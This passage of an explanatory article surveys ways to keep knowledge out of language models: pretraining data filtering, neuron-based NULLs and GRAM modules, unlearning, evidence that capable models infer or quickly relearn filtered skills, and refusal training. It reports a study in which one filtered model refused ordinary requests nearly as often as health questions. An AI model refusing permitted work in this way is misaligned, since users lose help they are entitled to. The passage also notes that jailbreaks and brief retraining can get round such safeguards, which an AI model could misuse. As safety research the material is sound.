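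Ghosal and colleagues tested whether the model knew a fact by checking whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. When they switched from an article's own neurons to those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in the first article but kept those that other articles also contained. Two ordinary unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

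Some facts that appeared in only one article survived. They also survived when the researchers retrained the model from scratch without that article, so the model must have been able to infer or guess them from the rest of Wikipedia. NULLs might remove the name of Ana's mother, Beth, if only one article gave it, but would fail if Beth's article also listed her children or if the model could infer the relationship from what other articles said about Carl.

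The method also removes everything that appears only in the article, including Ana's birthplace if no other article gives it. A developer could in principle treat each sentence as its own source, but Ghosal and colleagues haven't reported testing this.

Switching off an article's neurons leaves its contents in the weights. Permanently deleting the neurons would remove the contents but also affect other articles, since two articles share an average of 1.25 of their 100 neurons. Deleting one article's neurons would do little harm, but deleting those of 100 articles would remove about 72% of the pool, so a developer couldn't permanently remove thousands of articles this way without damaging the rest.

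### What a capable model can work out

A model may partly make up for missing data through what it learns elsewhere. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured this in several domains, with the clearest results in chess. They trained models on games without any checks, then gave them positions where the king was in check. Among the legal replies, the models gave the top rank to the move actually played in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as models with full training (68% to 71%).

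The models lacked the rule that a player must answer a check. In a related experiment, a model received games containing checks as input but was never trained to predict the replies to those checks. It gave about half its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king hadn't been in check. A fully trained model gave those moves 2%.

When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training, the models' most advanced checkpoints learned the rule about escaping check with less than 1% of the data an untrained model would need, or 3% to 7.5% including the steps required to restart training. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled version of the rule that was equally hard for an untrained model. The models had therefore learned something about escaping check in particular, rather than just becoming faster learners in general.

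As the models improved, they fell further behind fully trained models on the missing skill. Rathi and Radford found a widening gap too, as did Roland and colleagues. But the improved models also learned the skill more easily later. Marosi and Antal saw the same quick recovery in a model with 7 billion weights after they filtered out nearly all text about the programming language Rust. A filter can thus look more effective on larger models even though undoing it takes a smaller share of the original training effort.

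Chess moves and programming languages follow patterns that a model can learn from related material. Many facts follow no such pattern, so even a very capable model can't work out the telephone number of a stranger it has never read about. Who Ana's mother is falls in between, since a model can infer unstated facts from scattered documents and may encode family ties that no text states. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise scientific knowledge found in few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. If so, an exact laboratory protocol should be easier to keep out of a model than the general skill needed to devise one.

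### What remains inside

Refusal training usually leaves a fact in the model, whereas a model trained on filtered data contains only what it could learn from the remaining text. This difference matters most when a developer releases the weights. If users can reach the model only through the developer's servers, a classifier or a refusal can also block requests, and switching off a GRAM module would prevent a jailbreak from reaching the knowledge stored in it.

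A model can still recognise a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish medical from non-medical tokens, and the probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones. They then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained on data filtered by whole documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

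The result with placeholders seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that models which kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, but the tasks were different. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from everyday requests, and could do so by refusing unfamiliar text. Lee and colleagues' models had to separate hazardous biology from ordinary virology, where unfamiliarity would be a poor guide if the filter had removed much of both. Rathi and Radford's probes were also poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in filtered models, so filtering may make it harder to make fine distinctions within the subject it removes.

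Refusal training also has a practical advantage for single facts because it can be done after pretraining. Filtering, GRAM and NULLs all require the developer to decide before pretraining which subjects or documents might need to be removed. By the time Ana asks a company to stop its model from naming her mother, the model has already been pretrained. The company can train it to refuse, but it can't retrain a large model from scratch for each such request.
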